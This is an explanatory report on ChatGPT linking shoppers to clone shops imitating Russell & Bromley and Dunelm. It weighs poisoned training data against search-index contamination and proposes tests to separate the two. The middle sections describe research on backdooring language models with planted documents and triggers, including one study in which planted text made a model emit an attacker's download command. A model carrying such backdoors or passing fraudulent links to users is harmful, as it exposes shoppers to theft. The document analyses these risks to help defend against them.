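# The Ask Silver report on fake shopping sites in ChatGPT answers

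## What Ask Silver reported in June 2026

In June 2026 Ask Silver, a free scam-checking service in the United Kingdom, reported that ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, was linking to clone shops when people asked it for shopping advice. A clone shop is a website that copies a real retailer's name and look to take payments or card details from shoppers who mistake it for the real one. The clones imitated the British retailers Russell & Bromley, known for shoes and handbags, and Dunelm, which sells home furnishings.

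The Guardian ran the story first, on 7 June 2026, according to *ChatGPT empoisonné* (Baba Aissa, 2026), which the French technology site Numerama published the next morning. The main first-hand account is a National Trading Standards press release, *‘Poisoned’ AI models recommending scam websites to consumers*, which presents the finding on behalf of both that body and Ask Silver. The release is undated, but National Trading Standards' *Latest Headlines* lists it under 9 June. Much of the later coverage followed the Guardian rather than the release, and the two versions differ in places.

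### The two organisations and how they found the clones

Alex Somervell and Jonny Pryn set up Ask Silver in May 2024, after criminals took £150,000 from a close relative of Somervell's through cryptocurrency scams. According to *Interview with Ask Silver* (Browning, 2024), a user sends a screenshot or photo of something suspicious over WhatsApp and gets a coloured flag back within moments. Red means the item matches a scam already on the system, and amber means there is no match but something in the picture looks wrong. The founders left out green, so the mildest flag is yellow, which still advises caution. The checker also accepts web addresses. According to Which?'s *Scam-busting tools to know about*, it visits the page to look for warning signs, looks up the company behind it and searches for reports and reviews.

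This is free for consumers. Somervell told Browning that he expected the long-term business to be tools for banks, several of which were trying the product at the time. Ask Silver's website still has a section for banks.

National Trading Standards (NTS) is a public body that handles consumer-protection enforcement too large for a single local council. Senior heads of local trading standards services in England and Wales sit on its board, under an independent chair. Its Scams Team runs a public campaign called Friends Against Scams, and the campaign's page *Ask Silver* offers visitors a checker that Ask Silver supplies. The two bodies were therefore already partners when they made the announcement, in which they recommend Ask Silver's product. Ask Silver sells scam detection, so it also has something to gain from news of a new kind of scam. These interests don't make the clone shops less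 real, but they are a reason to want the underlying data, and the two bodies published very little of it.

Somervell credits the discovery to the thousands of people who use the checker. Most likely, some of them sent in clone shops and staff then traced where visitors to those shops were coming from, but National Trading Standards and Ask Silver do not explain that step. If so, Ask Silver started with websites that had already made somebody suspicious, then looked for them in ChatGPT. That method can show that fake shops appear in ChatGPT's answers, but not how often, because nobody drew a sample of the answers and counted the bad ones.

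### What ChatGPT returned

One of Ask Silver's questions to ChatGPT is public. Landymore's *ChatGPT Caught Recommending “Products” That Are Just Scams* quotes it as a request for "popular Russell & Bromley purses and bags". This is an ordinary shopping request that names the brand and shows no sign of bargain-hunting, so a shopper would reasonably expect links to the brand's own site.

The answer contained product suggestions, prices and links to sources. Some of those links went to fraudulent copies of the Russell & Bromley site, according to Retail Gazette's *Scam warning as fake retailer websites appearing in ChatGPT search results* (2026). Nobody has said publicly how many links the answer held, how many were fraudulent, where the others led, or where the clones appeared in the list. Ask Silver also found Dunelm clones among the sources for ChatGPT's shopping recommendations, though the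 question that produced them is not public.

The clone sites' operators copied the retailer's branding and advertised discounts of up to 80%. Most of the addresses combined the brand's name with a plausible word, such as "official", "london" or "onlineuk". The address for the Dunelm clone used a misspelling, "duneilmuk", with an extra "i". A customer who ordered would pay for goods that never arrived.

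### How a chatbot comes to show a link

Several explanations of the case depend on how an AI answer is made. An AI answer here means the text, with its links, that a chatbot or AI search tool writes in reply to a question. The answer can draw on two separate stores of web pages.

ChatGPT's sentences come from a language model, a system that writes by repeatedly predicting the most likely next word. OpenAI's help pages explain that during training, the model analyses a very large amount of text and other material, called training data, for patterns such as which words tend to appear together. The model has no access to this data once training ends. OpenAI compares it to a teacher who can explain a subject because she has learned how its ideas relate. A model working only from its training could describe a Russell & Bromley loafer reasonably well, but it could not give today's price, and its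 training data would contain nothing about a shop that opened after training ended.

For anything current, ChatGPT relies on retrieval, in which software looks up web pages when the user asks a question and gives them to the model to write from. OpenAI says ChatGPT search sometimes uses outside search providers, in which case it typically rewrites the user's question into one or more narrower queries and sends those to the providers. A request for a brand's popular bags might become one query for the brand's name plus "handbags" and another for prices. The model writes its list from the pages returned, and the answer includes the links.

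The lookup draws on a search index, a stored catalogue of pages that a program called a crawler has already visited, rather than searching the live web each time. According to Axios' *What OpenAI knows about you* (2024), OpenAI uses one crawler, GPTBot, to gather pages for training future models and another, OAI-SearchBot, for ChatGPT's search function. A page can therefore be in the search index without having been in the training data, or the reverse.

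A source link is the web address that appears in or beside an AI answer as the origin of what it says. In ChatGPT, a button marked "Sources" opens the list. A source link identifies the page behind a statement but doesn't guarantee anything about whoever runs that page, and OpenAI warns users that search results and citations can be incomplete, outdated or incorrect. A reader who follows a bad link in an answer about history loses a few minutes, but in a shopping answer the link is also the way into the shop. If the price of a handbag came from a cloned site, the citation is accurate, but a customer who clicks on it lands on the fraudulent site.

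A cloned site could in principle reach a ChatGPT answer through either the model's training data or OpenAI's search index. NTS and Ask Silver pointed to the training data and suggested that criminals had "poisoned" it. In its reply, OpenAI mentioned only its search index.

### A brand with no website of its own

Russell & Bromley was an unusually good target in the first half of 2026. The company had traded since about 1880 and had been losing money for some time. Retail Gazette's *Russell & Bromley confirm losses of £12m in 2025* (2026) gives revenue of £44.3m for the eleven months to November 2025, and a loss of £12.1m before interest, tax and amortisation. On 21 January 2026 the company went into administration, a British procedure in which outside insolvency specialists take control of a failing company. The administrators, from Interpath, immediately sold it to Next, a much larger clothing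 retailer, in a "pre-pack" sale, meaning one arranged in advance. Next paid £2.5m for the brand and its intellectual property and another £1.3m for the stock, according to Retail Gazette's *Russell & Bromley plots high street comeback months after collapse* (2026). It also took on three of the shops.

The Gazette's *Appointment of Administrators* (2026), an entry in the official public record, shows that administrators also took over Russell & Bromley Online Ltd, a separate company for sales outside shops. Online sales had stopped by 23 January, pending the transfer to Next, according to Fibre2Fashion's *Next takes over Russell & Bromley brand, key London stores* (2026).

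They had not resumed under the brand's own name when Ask Silver made its find. In *What is the current status of Russell & Bromley?*, a page of customer questions and answers, Next told shoppers that the old operator had ceased trading, that Next had acquired the brand and its domain names, and that it would operate Russell & Bromley "in the near future". It invited former customers to shop with Next until then. A few physical stores were still open. Smith (2026), in *NEXT reopens Russell & Bromley location following closure*, reported on 22 May that Next had just added a fourth, in Richmond, and that the administrators had made 332 people redundant across the head office and the other stores. Next's wider revival of the brand on the high street began only in September, with a shop in Oxford.

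So for several months a well-known retailer had customers but no website. Anna Jones of Ask Silver centred her explanation on this. TechSpot quotes her as saying that scammers appeared to be taking advantage of the administration, because the official site had gone but people would probably still be searching for it. When a retailer is trading normally, its own site is the obvious result for a search on its name. Once that site is gone, the remaining pages that use the name, including any clones, have much less competition.

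Fraudsters had exploited retail collapses well before this. Which?'s *Scammers are impersonating Wilko on copycat websites promising huge discounts* records that soon after the discount chain announced it had gone into administration, sponsored Facebook advertisements offered up to 90% off and led to copycat sites that collected personal and bank details. Which? had already found clones of the troubled clothing brand Joules, which Next now owns as well. Its *Shoppers targeted by copycat websites impersonating Joules* gives the example of a dress that cost £44.95 on the real site and £13.49 on a fake one. The Russell & Bromley clones look like the same kind of scam, but customers reach them differently. The Wilko fraudsters used paid advertisements, while in Ask Silver's test the link came in an answer to a question the shopper might have asked anyway.

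Dunelm doesn't fit Jones's explanation, because it had not collapsed and its official website and app were running throughout. Fraudsters cloned its website anyway, and the clones appeared in ChatGPT's answers. Somebody had impersonated the company online before. Full Fact's *Dunelm isn’t selling garden furniture for less than £10* traces social media posts about a very cheap outdoor bench to a site that displayed Dunelm's logo but did not use Dunelm's web address.

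Fraudsters therefore do not need a shop's official site to be missing, though its absence may well help them. Of the five addresses that National Trading Standards published, four imitate Russell & Bromley and one imitates Dunelm, as one would expect if Russell & Bromley's missing site had attracted fraudsters. But five addresses is a very small sample, and the imbalance could equally reflect which shops Ask Silver's users happened to send in.

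### How the companies replied

OpenAI said it had removed the fraudulent websites from its search index and that users could report suspicious sites through a form. Next said it was "aware of the situation" and had been working to get the clones taken down. Dunelm told customers to use only its official website or app, and said it acts to remove fraudulent sites whenever it learns of them. TechSpot and Retail Gazette both reported the three replies, and none of the companies disputed Ask Silver's findings in either account.

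OpenAI's reply is the most informative. The company could only remove sites that were in its index, so the reply is the closest the case has to confirmation from outside the partnership that announced it. It also shows that OpenAI's action was limited to the index. Removing a page stops ChatGPT's search from drawing on that entry, but the clone stays online for anyone who reaches it through an advertisement, a text message or another search engine. Next and Dunelm described the separate job of getting the sites themselves taken down. OpenAI did not say how many sites it had removed, how long they had been in the index or how they had got there.

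### What is on record, and what the press added

The main facts are reasonably well established. Clone shops with known addresses existed, ChatGPT linked to some of them in answer to at least one ordinary question, and OpenAI acted on the report. NTS offered journalists screenshots of the websites and of the "AI conversation", so reporters could check for themselves.

Ask Silver and NTS did not publish how many questions Ask Silver had asked or how many answers contained a clone. They also did not give the version of ChatGPT, the dates of the tests, or whether repeating a question brought the same links, which matters because a chatbot's answers can change from one attempt to the next. They said the sites were getting hundreds of visitors a day through AI recommendations, but no published figures support this. They wrote of ChatGPT "and other large language models", but every public example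 involves ChatGPT.

The published lists of addresses differ. National Trading Standards (NTS) and Retail Gazette both include "russellandbromleylondon", "russellbromleyonlineuk" and "russell-and-bromley". For a fourth, NTS has "russellbromleyofficials", while Retail Gazette has "therussellbromleyofficial", which also appears in reports based on the Guardian's story. These may be two different shops or one address that somebody copied wrongly. Only NTS gives a Dunelm address. Both lists are of examples, so there could be more addresses, and neither shows which ones ChatGPT had linked to.

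Some news coverage made stronger claims than the original report. Android Authority's *ChatGPT was caught recommending fake scam stores* said that people who placed orders had lost money and had their payment details exposed. Such shops do operate this way, and it may have happened to someone, but neither Ask Silver nor NTS identified any victim who had come through ChatGPT or gave a total for losses. The same article said OpenAI had taken down some of the sites, but OpenAI had spoken only of its own index. Shah (2026), in *ChatGPT shopping results hijacked by cloned retail websites*, wrote that clones "increasingly appear" in ChatGPT's results, and TechChannel News' *Cloned retail sites seep into AI shopping results* said researchers were warning that poisoning campaigns were escalating. Ask Silver had not published measurements over time that would show an increase.

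Landymore described the clones as copies of "defunct websites", which is fair for Russell & Bromley but wrong for Dunelm. In November, Landymore (2026) repeated the description in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, alongside the results of a much larger test.

Jones told the Guardian that the model behind ChatGPT might have been poisoned. Two days later, National Trading Standards opened its release by stating as fact that criminals were poisoning AI models to make them recommend scam websites.

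## The case that the model's training data was poisoned

Training-data poisoning means planting documents in the text that a language model learns from, to make the model behave as the planter wants. National Trading Standards (NTS) committed itself to this explanation, but gave no evidence that anyone had done this in the Russell & Bromley or Dunelm cases. Its only support was a footnote citing a research paper about what attackers could do. Louise Baxter of NTS and Alex Somervell of Ask Silver, both quoted in the same release, don't mention poisoning and talk only about scam sites turning up in AI results.

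Anna Jones of Ask Silver had said only that poisoning was possible, and Retail Gazette's account of her comments uses the word for malicious content in any information that AI systems may draw from. TechSpot similarly wrote of "the data it relies on". Both definitions are broad enough to include the web pages that ChatGPT looks up when a user asks a question. AARP, the American organisation for older people, quotes a researcher at the security company Norton who uses "AI content poisoning" for bogus shops that scammers have designed to show up in AI results. The claim is hard to dispute in this broad sense, since OpenAI did have the fake sites in its search index. NTS's narrower claim about training data needs much more evidence.

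### The study that NTS cites

The paper in the footnote is *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and Anthropic, an AI company that competes with OpenAI. The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Each model's training text included 100, 250 or 500 planted documents containing a trigger, a particular string of characters. The researchers then compared what the models wrote with and without the trigger in the prompt.

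With 250 documents, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise, but the attack failed with 100. Model size mattered surprisingly little. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training text, which would be an enormous quantity for a large model. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the text. Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern when the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and when they planted examples in a later stage of training to make chatbots comply with harmful requests.

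NTS concluded that influencing AI systems may be easier and cheaper for criminals than people had thought. That is a fair reading of the numbers, since a clone shop with a separate page for every shoe and handbag could easily have more than 250 pages.

But making a model produce gibberish is very different from making it recommend a particular shop. Souly and colleagues acknowledged that they had tested a narrow set of behaviours and had not demonstrated a successful attack from start to finish. They also had not checked whether the effect survives the further training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. Extra training on clean text gradually weakened the language switch. Anthropic's own summary limits the result to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger. Later experiments in *A Solvable Theory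 of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) suggest that a model's sensitivity to poisoning also changes during training, which is another reason not to assume that the figure of 250 applies to ChatGPT.

### What would have to be true

For poisoned training data to explain the clone shops in ChatGPT's answers, four things would have to be true:

- The clones were on the web before the model's training data ended.
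- Their pages got into that data.
- The pages changed what the model writes about Russell & Bromley or Dunelm.
- That change produced the links that Ask Silver saw.

There is a reasonable case that the model's training data was poisoned, though the dates are the main difficulty. OpenAI trains its models partly on public web pages, and a few hundred pages can be enough to give a model a new behaviour. Researchers have since trained models to connect a company's name with an attacker's web address, and widely used chatbots already reproduce real scam addresses without searching the web.

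### The training cut-offs

A model's knowledge cut-off is the date its training data stops. When the story broke in June 2026, ChatGPT's default model was GPT-5.5 Instant, which had begun replacing GPT-5.3 Instant on 5 May, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026). OpenAI's *chat-latest*, a reference page for developers, gives GPT-5.5 Instant's cut-off as 31 August 2025. For the more powerful GPT-5.5, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* gives 1 December 2025. Russell & Bromley collapsed on 21 January 2026, nearly five months after GPT-5.5 Instant's cut-off and seven weeks after GPT-5.5's.

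So if fraudsters built the clones to exploit the collapse, as Jones suggested, neither model should have had them in its training data. Her point about the missing website also counts against a training explanation, because Russell & Bromley still had its own website until the cut-off, and the training data would have connected the brand with years of references to the real address. The website Jones described as missing disappeared only in 2026, when its absence could affect a live web search.

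This argument is limited because fraudsters may have cloned Russell & Bromley before it collapsed. They also clone healthy retailers such as Dunelm, for which the January date has no significance. Registration dates for the five addresses would help a great deal, but neither NTS nor Ask Silver has published them. If a site first went up after August 2025, the default model is very unlikely to have learned about it in training.

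It is also unclear which model Ask Silver used. A test before May would probably have reached GPT-5.3 Instant, which is older and unlikely to have had more recent data. OpenAI sometimes changes the model behind ChatGPT without changing its name. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records an update to the Instant model on 24 June, but that was after the story broke, and in early July OpenAI's *Chat Latest* still gave the August cut-off. Developers can add some material from after the cut-off date in later stages of training. Even so, the August cut-off makes training a very unlikely source for any clone that went up in 2026.

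Later models don't have this protection. OpenAI's *Models* gives a cut-off of 30 April 2026 for GPT-6 Astra, a newer flagship. By then Russell & Bromley had been without a working online shop for three months, and the model's training data could include the clones.

### Whether clone pages would get into the data

Even if some of the clones did exist in time to be in the training data, nobody outside OpenAI can check whether a particular shop was included. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) says that the company trained the model partly on publicly available internet data, after filtering it for quality and harmful content, but doesn't say which sites it used.

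In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how much planted text gets through filters of this kind. They simulated planted comments on web pages and ran the pages through the public filtering system behind an open model. Of the pages where the comment came through text extraction, 5.5% survived the filters, slightly below the 7.2% for pages with ordinary comments. The filters removed most pages of either kind and had no particular ability to detect the planted text.

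A quality filter would probably score a clone of a retailer's pages about as highly as the retailer's own site. Deduplication, in which developers delete repeated documents, might be more likely to remove the clone because its text is copied. A large clone shop could plausibly get a few pages into a training set, but there is no evidence that any of these shops did.

### From a brand name to a web address

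The trigger in Souly and colleagues' experiments was an odd string that no shopper would type. For poisoning to work on a shopper, the brand's name would have to act as the trigger, and the model would have to respond with a believable recommendation and the wrong address. Two experiments from 2026 come closer to this, but their results support different conclusions.

Graf and colleagues tested whether planted text could make a model favour one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. When planted text made up 0.1% of its training data, their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, rated the favoured company's version of a statement as more likely 71.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for an unpoisoned model. After both models went through instruction tuning, which teaches a model to respond to requests, the difference shrank from 19 percentage points to 2.6. Small models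 kept more of the effect than large ones, which is mildly reassuring about ChatGPT.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, got a much stronger result with a memorised address than with a general preference for a brand. They trained models to operate a computer by typing commands. The planted documents linked a company's name in a file's path to a command to download and run a program from an attacker's web address. The link survived all the later training. Their largest model, with 4 billion parameters, produced the command for 92.7% of the test prompts that contained the name, and almost never without a trigger. A prompt counted as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command, so the rate for a single attempt would be lower. Here the effect grew with model size, from 13.1% for the smallest model.

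This is the best experimental support for the poisoning theory. The user typed nothing strange, and the model gave a specific address that the attacker had chosen. But the planted documents again made up 0.1% of the training text, or about half a million documents by the paper's figures. When Hu and colleagues cut the number to 2,500, using a rare string as the trigger, the success rate fell from 20% to 1.4%. They did not test the company name with the smaller number of documents. They expect much larger models to be at least as vulnerable, but could not afford to train one.

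A clone shop's address would also have to compete with the retailer's real one, whereas the planted file locations probably had no competition. The real addresses of Russell & Bromley and Dunelm had been on the web for years, and a few hundred clone pages would have to outweigh all the pages that gave them. No published experiment has tested whether a false address can replace a known retailer's real one.

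### Scam addresses that nobody planted for a model

"Poisoning" implies that criminals set out to change how a model behaves, and finding a fake shop's address in the training data wouldn't establish that. A fraudster may have built the clone shop only to fool shoppers, and a crawler may have happened to collect it. A model trained on the site could then give shoppers the address even though nobody had attacked the model.

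The evidence for this accidental kind of contamination is stronger because it comes from models that people use. In *Scam2Prompt*, Chen, Saba and colleagues (2025) tested four widely used models without web search and without planting anything in their training data. They used language models to turn the pages of known scam sites into ordinary-sounding programming requests, then gave the requests to the four models. On average, 4.24% of the programs the models wrote contained a malicious address.

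Chen and colleagues then collected 1,377 requests that had produced malicious code from all four models and tried them on seven newer ones. The newer models produced malicious code at rates from 12.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 47.3% for a DeepSeek model, with GPT-5 at 22%. About a quarter of the requests named a scam site, but leaving those out barely changes GPT-5's rate. The researchers present the second set as a stress test, and the first set also started from scam pages, so neither measures how often an ordinary user would encounter a scam address.

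One case they describe closely resembles the Russell & Bromley case. In November 2024 a ChatGPT user asked for a program to buy cryptocurrency through a particular trading platform. The platform had no official interface for outside programs, but fraudsters had created a fake one. ChatGPT's code sent the user's wallet key to the fraudsters' address, and he lost about $2,500. The fraudsters had spread documentation for the fake service across several sites that programmers trust. This would help deceive human readers and also expose the address to crawlers. It is difficult to tell from the outside which they intended.

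Chen and colleagues infer from the models' output that the scam addresses were in the training data. They are probably right about most of them, but a model can also make up a plausible address that happens to belong to a fraudster. One of the clones was at "russell-and-bromley", which is close to what anyone would guess.

### Where the links came from

Chen and colleagues ran their main tests without search, so the addresses came from the models alone. The clone sites in Ask Silver's report appeared among ChatGPT's sources, which is stronger evidence that ChatGPT found them through search than that it learned them in training. OpenAI's reply about its search index is also consistent with search.

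Training could still have played a smaller part. OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant is better than its predecessor at deciding when to search, and a model's training also affects how it words a query and which results it uses. If a clone's address was in the training data, the model might be more likely to pick that clone from a page of results. This is speculative, and the clone would still have to be in the search index.

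Ask Silver could test the training explanation by asking the same model the same question with web search turned off, enough times to allow for variation in the answers. If the clone addresses kept appearing, the model would have learned them in training or be guessing them, and removing the sites from the search index would not solve the problem. If the addresses appeared only with search on, poisoned training data would explain little of the problem. Neither Ask Silver nor NTS has published such a test.

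## The case that ChatGPT's web search found the fake shops

Web search fits the dates that count against poisoned training data. A clone of Russell & Bromley that opened in February 2026 was too new for the training data of ChatGPT's default model, but a crawler could have collected it any day before Ask Silver's question. The search explanation also doesn't require an attack on the model. The clone only had to be in an index and rank high enough for ChatGPT to use it, with no later check blocking the link before it reached the shopper.

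### From the question to the link

According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may search the web automatically when a question would benefit from current information, and users can also start a search themselves. A request for a shop's popular bags is likely to trigger a search because stock and prices keep changing.

The model can rewrite the question as search queries in more than one round. In OpenAI's example, a biotech researcher asks about new cancer drugs aimed at a target called CCR8. ChatGPT might first send a search partner the query "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025", then use the results to write a narrower query about one drug, CHS-114. So a clone that turns up in the first round could influence the second, for instance by supplying the name of a handbag to look for. Saved memories and the user's approximate location can also affect the queries, so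 two shoppers who type the same words may get different pages.

To be eligible for OpenAI's own search results, a site must allow the OAI-SearchBot crawler, and its host must accept traffic from the crawler's IP addresses. A cloned shop can meet these conditions as easily as a real one. OpenAI says it ranks results on several factors intended to help users find relevant, reliable information, but it does not list those factors or describe any check on who owns a site.

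A search tool may pass the model only a small part of each page. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, describes the usual arrangement in its documentation for a similar tool. Each result consists of a title, a web address and a snippet of text, which the model uses to write an answer with citations. The version of web search that OpenAI sells to developers can also open a page and look for words within it. If ChatGPT worked only from snippets, it might not have received the details that would make a careful shopper suspicious, such as a missing company address or an odd checkout page.

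The links come last. In the developer version, each citation includes the page's address and title, and marks where the passage that used it starts and ends. The "Sources" panel in ChatGPT itself is less precise because it shows cited sources together with "other relevant links", so a clone could appear there without having supplied any of the answer.

### How ChatGPT chooses products and shops

When a question suggests that someone wants to buy something, ChatGPT can also show product listings, with pictures, prices and places to buy. These are separate from the source links. OpenAI's *Shopping with ChatGPT Search* gives three inputs to the choice of products:

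- product data, such as prices and descriptions, from OpenAI's own and outside providers, along with other outside content
- responses that the model generates before it considers any new search results
- OpenAI's safety standards and product policies.

Because of the second input, training can affect shopping answers even when search supplies the links. The model might have learned in training which Russell & Bromley styles had been popular, and a search for those styles might then lead to a clone. The training data could therefore help bring a shopper to a fake site even if it contained no fake sites.

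Once the user selects a product, ChatGPT may list merchants that sell it. OpenAI says it ranks them on factors like availability, price, quality and whether the merchant is the maker or primary seller. That last factor should favour the real retailer. Price and availability could favour a clone, since a shop that never sends anything can advertise every item as in stock at 80% off. ChatGPT may also label one of the offers "Best price". OpenAI doesn't say how much weight each factor gets.

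Shops can get into product listings in some ways that don't exist for source links. Merchants can apply to send OpenAI a direct feed of their products, and OpenAI says large American retailers including Target and Best Buy have already connected theirs. Shops that run on Shopify's online store software get in through Shopify's catalogue. To use these routes, a fraudster would have to get an application approved or open a Shopify account, whereas a source link needs only a page in the index.

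That doesn't show that OpenAI checks the shops in its listings more strictly. OpenAI's *Shopping from Shopify merchants in ChatGPT* refers merchants to Shopify's guidance on which stores are eligible. OpenAI also takes merchant data from other outside providers, and it doesn't describe checking that a shop belongs to the brand whose name it uses, however the shop came to be listed. It says that it does not verify reviews and ratings.

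When someone submits an ad, OpenAI may send a separate crawler, OAI-AdsBot, to check that the linked page is safe and complies with its policies. OpenAI doesn't mention such a check in its description of its search crawler. It says that ChatGPT's shopping research feature, which reads shops' product pages directly, avoids "low-quality or spammy sites", but a good copy of a well-designed shop might not look low-quality or spammy. OpenAI may well run other checks without disclosing them, since a full list would help fraudsters get round them.

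OpenAI also revises its documentation. In August 2026 it told shoppers that its partnerships did not influence product results. By December it had removed that assurance from the page, though it still said the results were not ads. The current description may therefore not match how ChatGPT worked when Ask Silver tested it.

Retail Gazette reports that the Russell & Bromley and Dunelm clones appeared among ChatGPT's sources, and the published accounts don't mention a clone in a merchant list. ChatGPT therefore more likely found the fake shops through ordinary web search.

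### The Russell & Bromley question, worked through

A simple formula describes an answer that uses search:

answer = M(q, D)

M is the trained model, q is the question, and D is the set of pages the search returns. Poisoned training data would change M, whereas a clone in the search results changes only D.

Ask Silver's request, q, was for popular Russell & Bromley purses and bags. Suppose ChatGPT turned it into two queries, "Russell & Bromley handbags" and "Russell & Bromley bag prices", and kept the five best results for each. In December 2025 the retailer's own site would have had pages of bags with names, pictures and prices, and many other websites would have linked to it. A clone using the same words would probably have ranked below those pages, so the retrieved results, D, would have been mostly genuine pages.

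By May 2026 the retailer's online shop was gone. The genuine pages that still mentioned the brand would have included news reports about the administration, Next's answers to former customers, old fashion articles and perhaps second-hand listings. Few of these would show a range of bags with current prices, but a clone would, because its operators had built it to look like the missing shop. The clone could easily have been the closest match left in the index, even if the fraudsters had never considered AI. The same M, working in the same way as before, would then have produced a list of bags with links to the clone.

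The queries and the number of results here are invented, but the outcome fits what Ask Silver described. If the prices in ChatGPT's answers matched a clone's discounted prices, they almost certainly came from the clone, because a model trained in 2025 would be more likely to reproduce the retailer's old prices. The screenshots that National Trading Standards offered to journalists might show whether the prices match, but no published account compares them.

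The formula doesn't explain why the model included the clone in its answer. The model had very probably learned the retailer's real address in training, so it had some basis for treating "russellbromleyonlineuk" as suspect. A more careful model might have left the page out or warned the shopper, so the model could be partly at fault even if search supplied the link.

Other experiments suggest that models often accept what a search returns. ConsumerAffairs (2026), which interviewed the marketing firm Fractl about the research, describes a test that put an invented company alongside five real competitors in simulated search results. Six of the nine models recommended the invented company in 94% to 100% of runs, and two more did so less often or with caveats. Only Claude Fable 5, the newest model in the test, consistently left it out and explained that it could not verify the company. The company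 did not exist, so none of the models could have learned about it in training. But because the researchers supplied the search results, the test doesn't show how easily a fake company gets into a real index or how high it would rank.

Ahrefs, which sells software for search marketing, also invented a brand, Xarumei, and questioned several chatbots about it. Ahrefs' *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results* reports that in an early phase of the test, two versions of ChatGPT got 53 or 54 of 56 questions right, making good use of the brand's website. Perplexity failed about 40% of the questions and confused Xarumei with the electronics maker Xiaomi. ChatGPT relied on the site that appeared to belong to the brand, however, and with a clone shop, the same habit would give the shopper the fraudster's products and prices.

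### How strong the evidence is

The source links suggest that search found the fake shops, since OpenAI's citations normally come from pages that a search has returned. OpenAI apparently also thought the index was the problem, because its remedy was to delete the page from the index. Deleting a page does not change the model, so if the model had learned the clone's address, OpenAI would have had to retrain it or block the address in its output.

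But this evidence doesn't prove that the index was the only cause. Removing the clones from the index would have been a sensible first step whatever the cause. OpenAI also has an interest in attributing the problem to the index, since it can delete a bad entry far more easily than it can repair a poisoned model. Still, given the source links and the training dates, it is a good inference that the index was the only cause.

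OpenAI responded similarly to a second case. *I got scammed out of $150 shopping via ChatGPT*, by Tom's Guide AI editor Amanda Caswell, describes how she ordered a swimsuit and a pair of shorts from what she took to be the official shop of a popular swimwear company. The 50% discount seemed good but not suspicious. Nothing arrived, and the real company had no record of her order. OpenAI told Tom's Guide that "a small number of potentially deceptive sites" had appeared in shopping-related results, that it had acted on the ones it had identified, and that it was improving its safeguards.

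Caswell is a named customer who lost money after following a ChatGPT recommendation. Ask Silver's report included no such customer. She thinks the problem was largely with the web rather than with AI. However, she doesn't name the company or reproduce the conversation, so we can't tell from her account whether ChatGPT found the shop through search. In its reply, OpenAI again discussed results and did not suggest that anyone had tampered with the model.

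Pages that ChatGPT finds through search could later become training data. OpenAI says it may use a single crawl for both search and training if a site allows both of the company's main crawlers. A clone that OpenAI collected for search in the spring of 2026 could therefore have ended up in a later model's training data, even if training had nothing to do with the links Ask Silver saw.

### The fake Kohl's shop

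TechSpot treats the absence of an official Russell & Bromley website as central to the scam, but AI search can also recommend a fake shop when the real retailer has a website. Kohl's, a large US department-store chain, still trades and has its own site. The internet security company Netcraft reports in *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* (2026) that an AI search tool, asked "What is the official Kohl's website?", recommended a fake shop. The fake site appeared to use AI-generated images and could have taken customers' money or payment details.

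The question clearly named the retailer and asked for its official site, which any major search index should contain. The failure was probably in how the tool ranked the pages or how the model chose among them, but Netcraft does not establish which. The word "official" may have helped the fake shop, since clone shops often use it, as in "russellbromleyofficials", while a real retailer has less reason to say its website is genuine.

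Netcraft blames retrieval for errors of this kind. In 2025 it tested AI assistants that did not browse the web. The models made up wrong addresses, most of which were unregistered or had no working site. In June 2026 it tested four tools that search the web and found live criminal sites in 1.7% of nearly 3,000 answers. It concluded that bad citations increasingly come from current web pages, which these tools have to assess quickly and with little information.

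This is plausible, but Netcraft tested different kinds of tools a year apart, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of search. A live site could also begin as an address that models invented. If they keep inventing the same one, a criminal can register it and wait for visitors, which Netcraft calls "slop-squatting". Netcraft, which sells services for finding and removing fake sites, doesn't name the tool in the Kohl's case or publish the pages that the tool retrieved.

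Even so, Kohl's, Dunelm and Caswell's swimwear company were all real businesses. So Jones's point about the missing website may be right for Russell & Bromley but not for most fake shops in AI answers.

### Tests that would separate the explanations

Three fairly simple tests could distinguish links that came from search from links that the model had learned in training.

| Test | If the links came from search | If the model had learned them |
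|---|---|---|
| Ask the same question with web search off | The clone addresses disappear | They still appear |
| Log the pages that the search retrieved | The clone is among them | The clone is in the answer but not in the log |
| Ask again after removal from the index | The deleted addresses disappear | They still appear |

Turning search off takes some care, because ChatGPT can start a search without being asked. A tester would have more control through OpenAI's interface for developers. According to Microsoft's guide to using OpenAI's models through that interface, a model can search only if the developer includes the search tool in the request. A tester could send the same question with and without the tool. They would need to use the same model that ChatGPT used at the time of the original test, since later models may have been trained on the clones.

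If a tester asked 100 times with search off and never saw a clone, a standard rule of thumb (three divided by the number of attempts) would put the true rate below about 3%, with 95% confidence. If a clone's address did appear, the tester would have to rule out coincidence. The Dunelm clone's "duneilmuk" would be the best address to look for, because a model is unlikely to produce the stray "i" by chance. If that address appeared repeatedly with search off, it would be strong evidence that the address had been in the training data.

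The log of retrieved pages would be the most direct evidence. OpenAI's *Web search*, a guide for developers, explains that the developer interface records when the model runs a search, opens a page or looks for something within a page, and usually the search queries too. Developers can also get the addresses that the model consulted but did not cite, according to *Key Findings for OpenAI Web Search, Raw*, an independent set of tests in which the interface returned 12 sources in every run. For the Russell & Bromley question, such a list would show whether any genuine shop was available and whether the clones were the only pages with prices. It would test both the role of search and Jones's explanation about the missing website. However, the developer interface may not search in exactly the way ChatGPT does.

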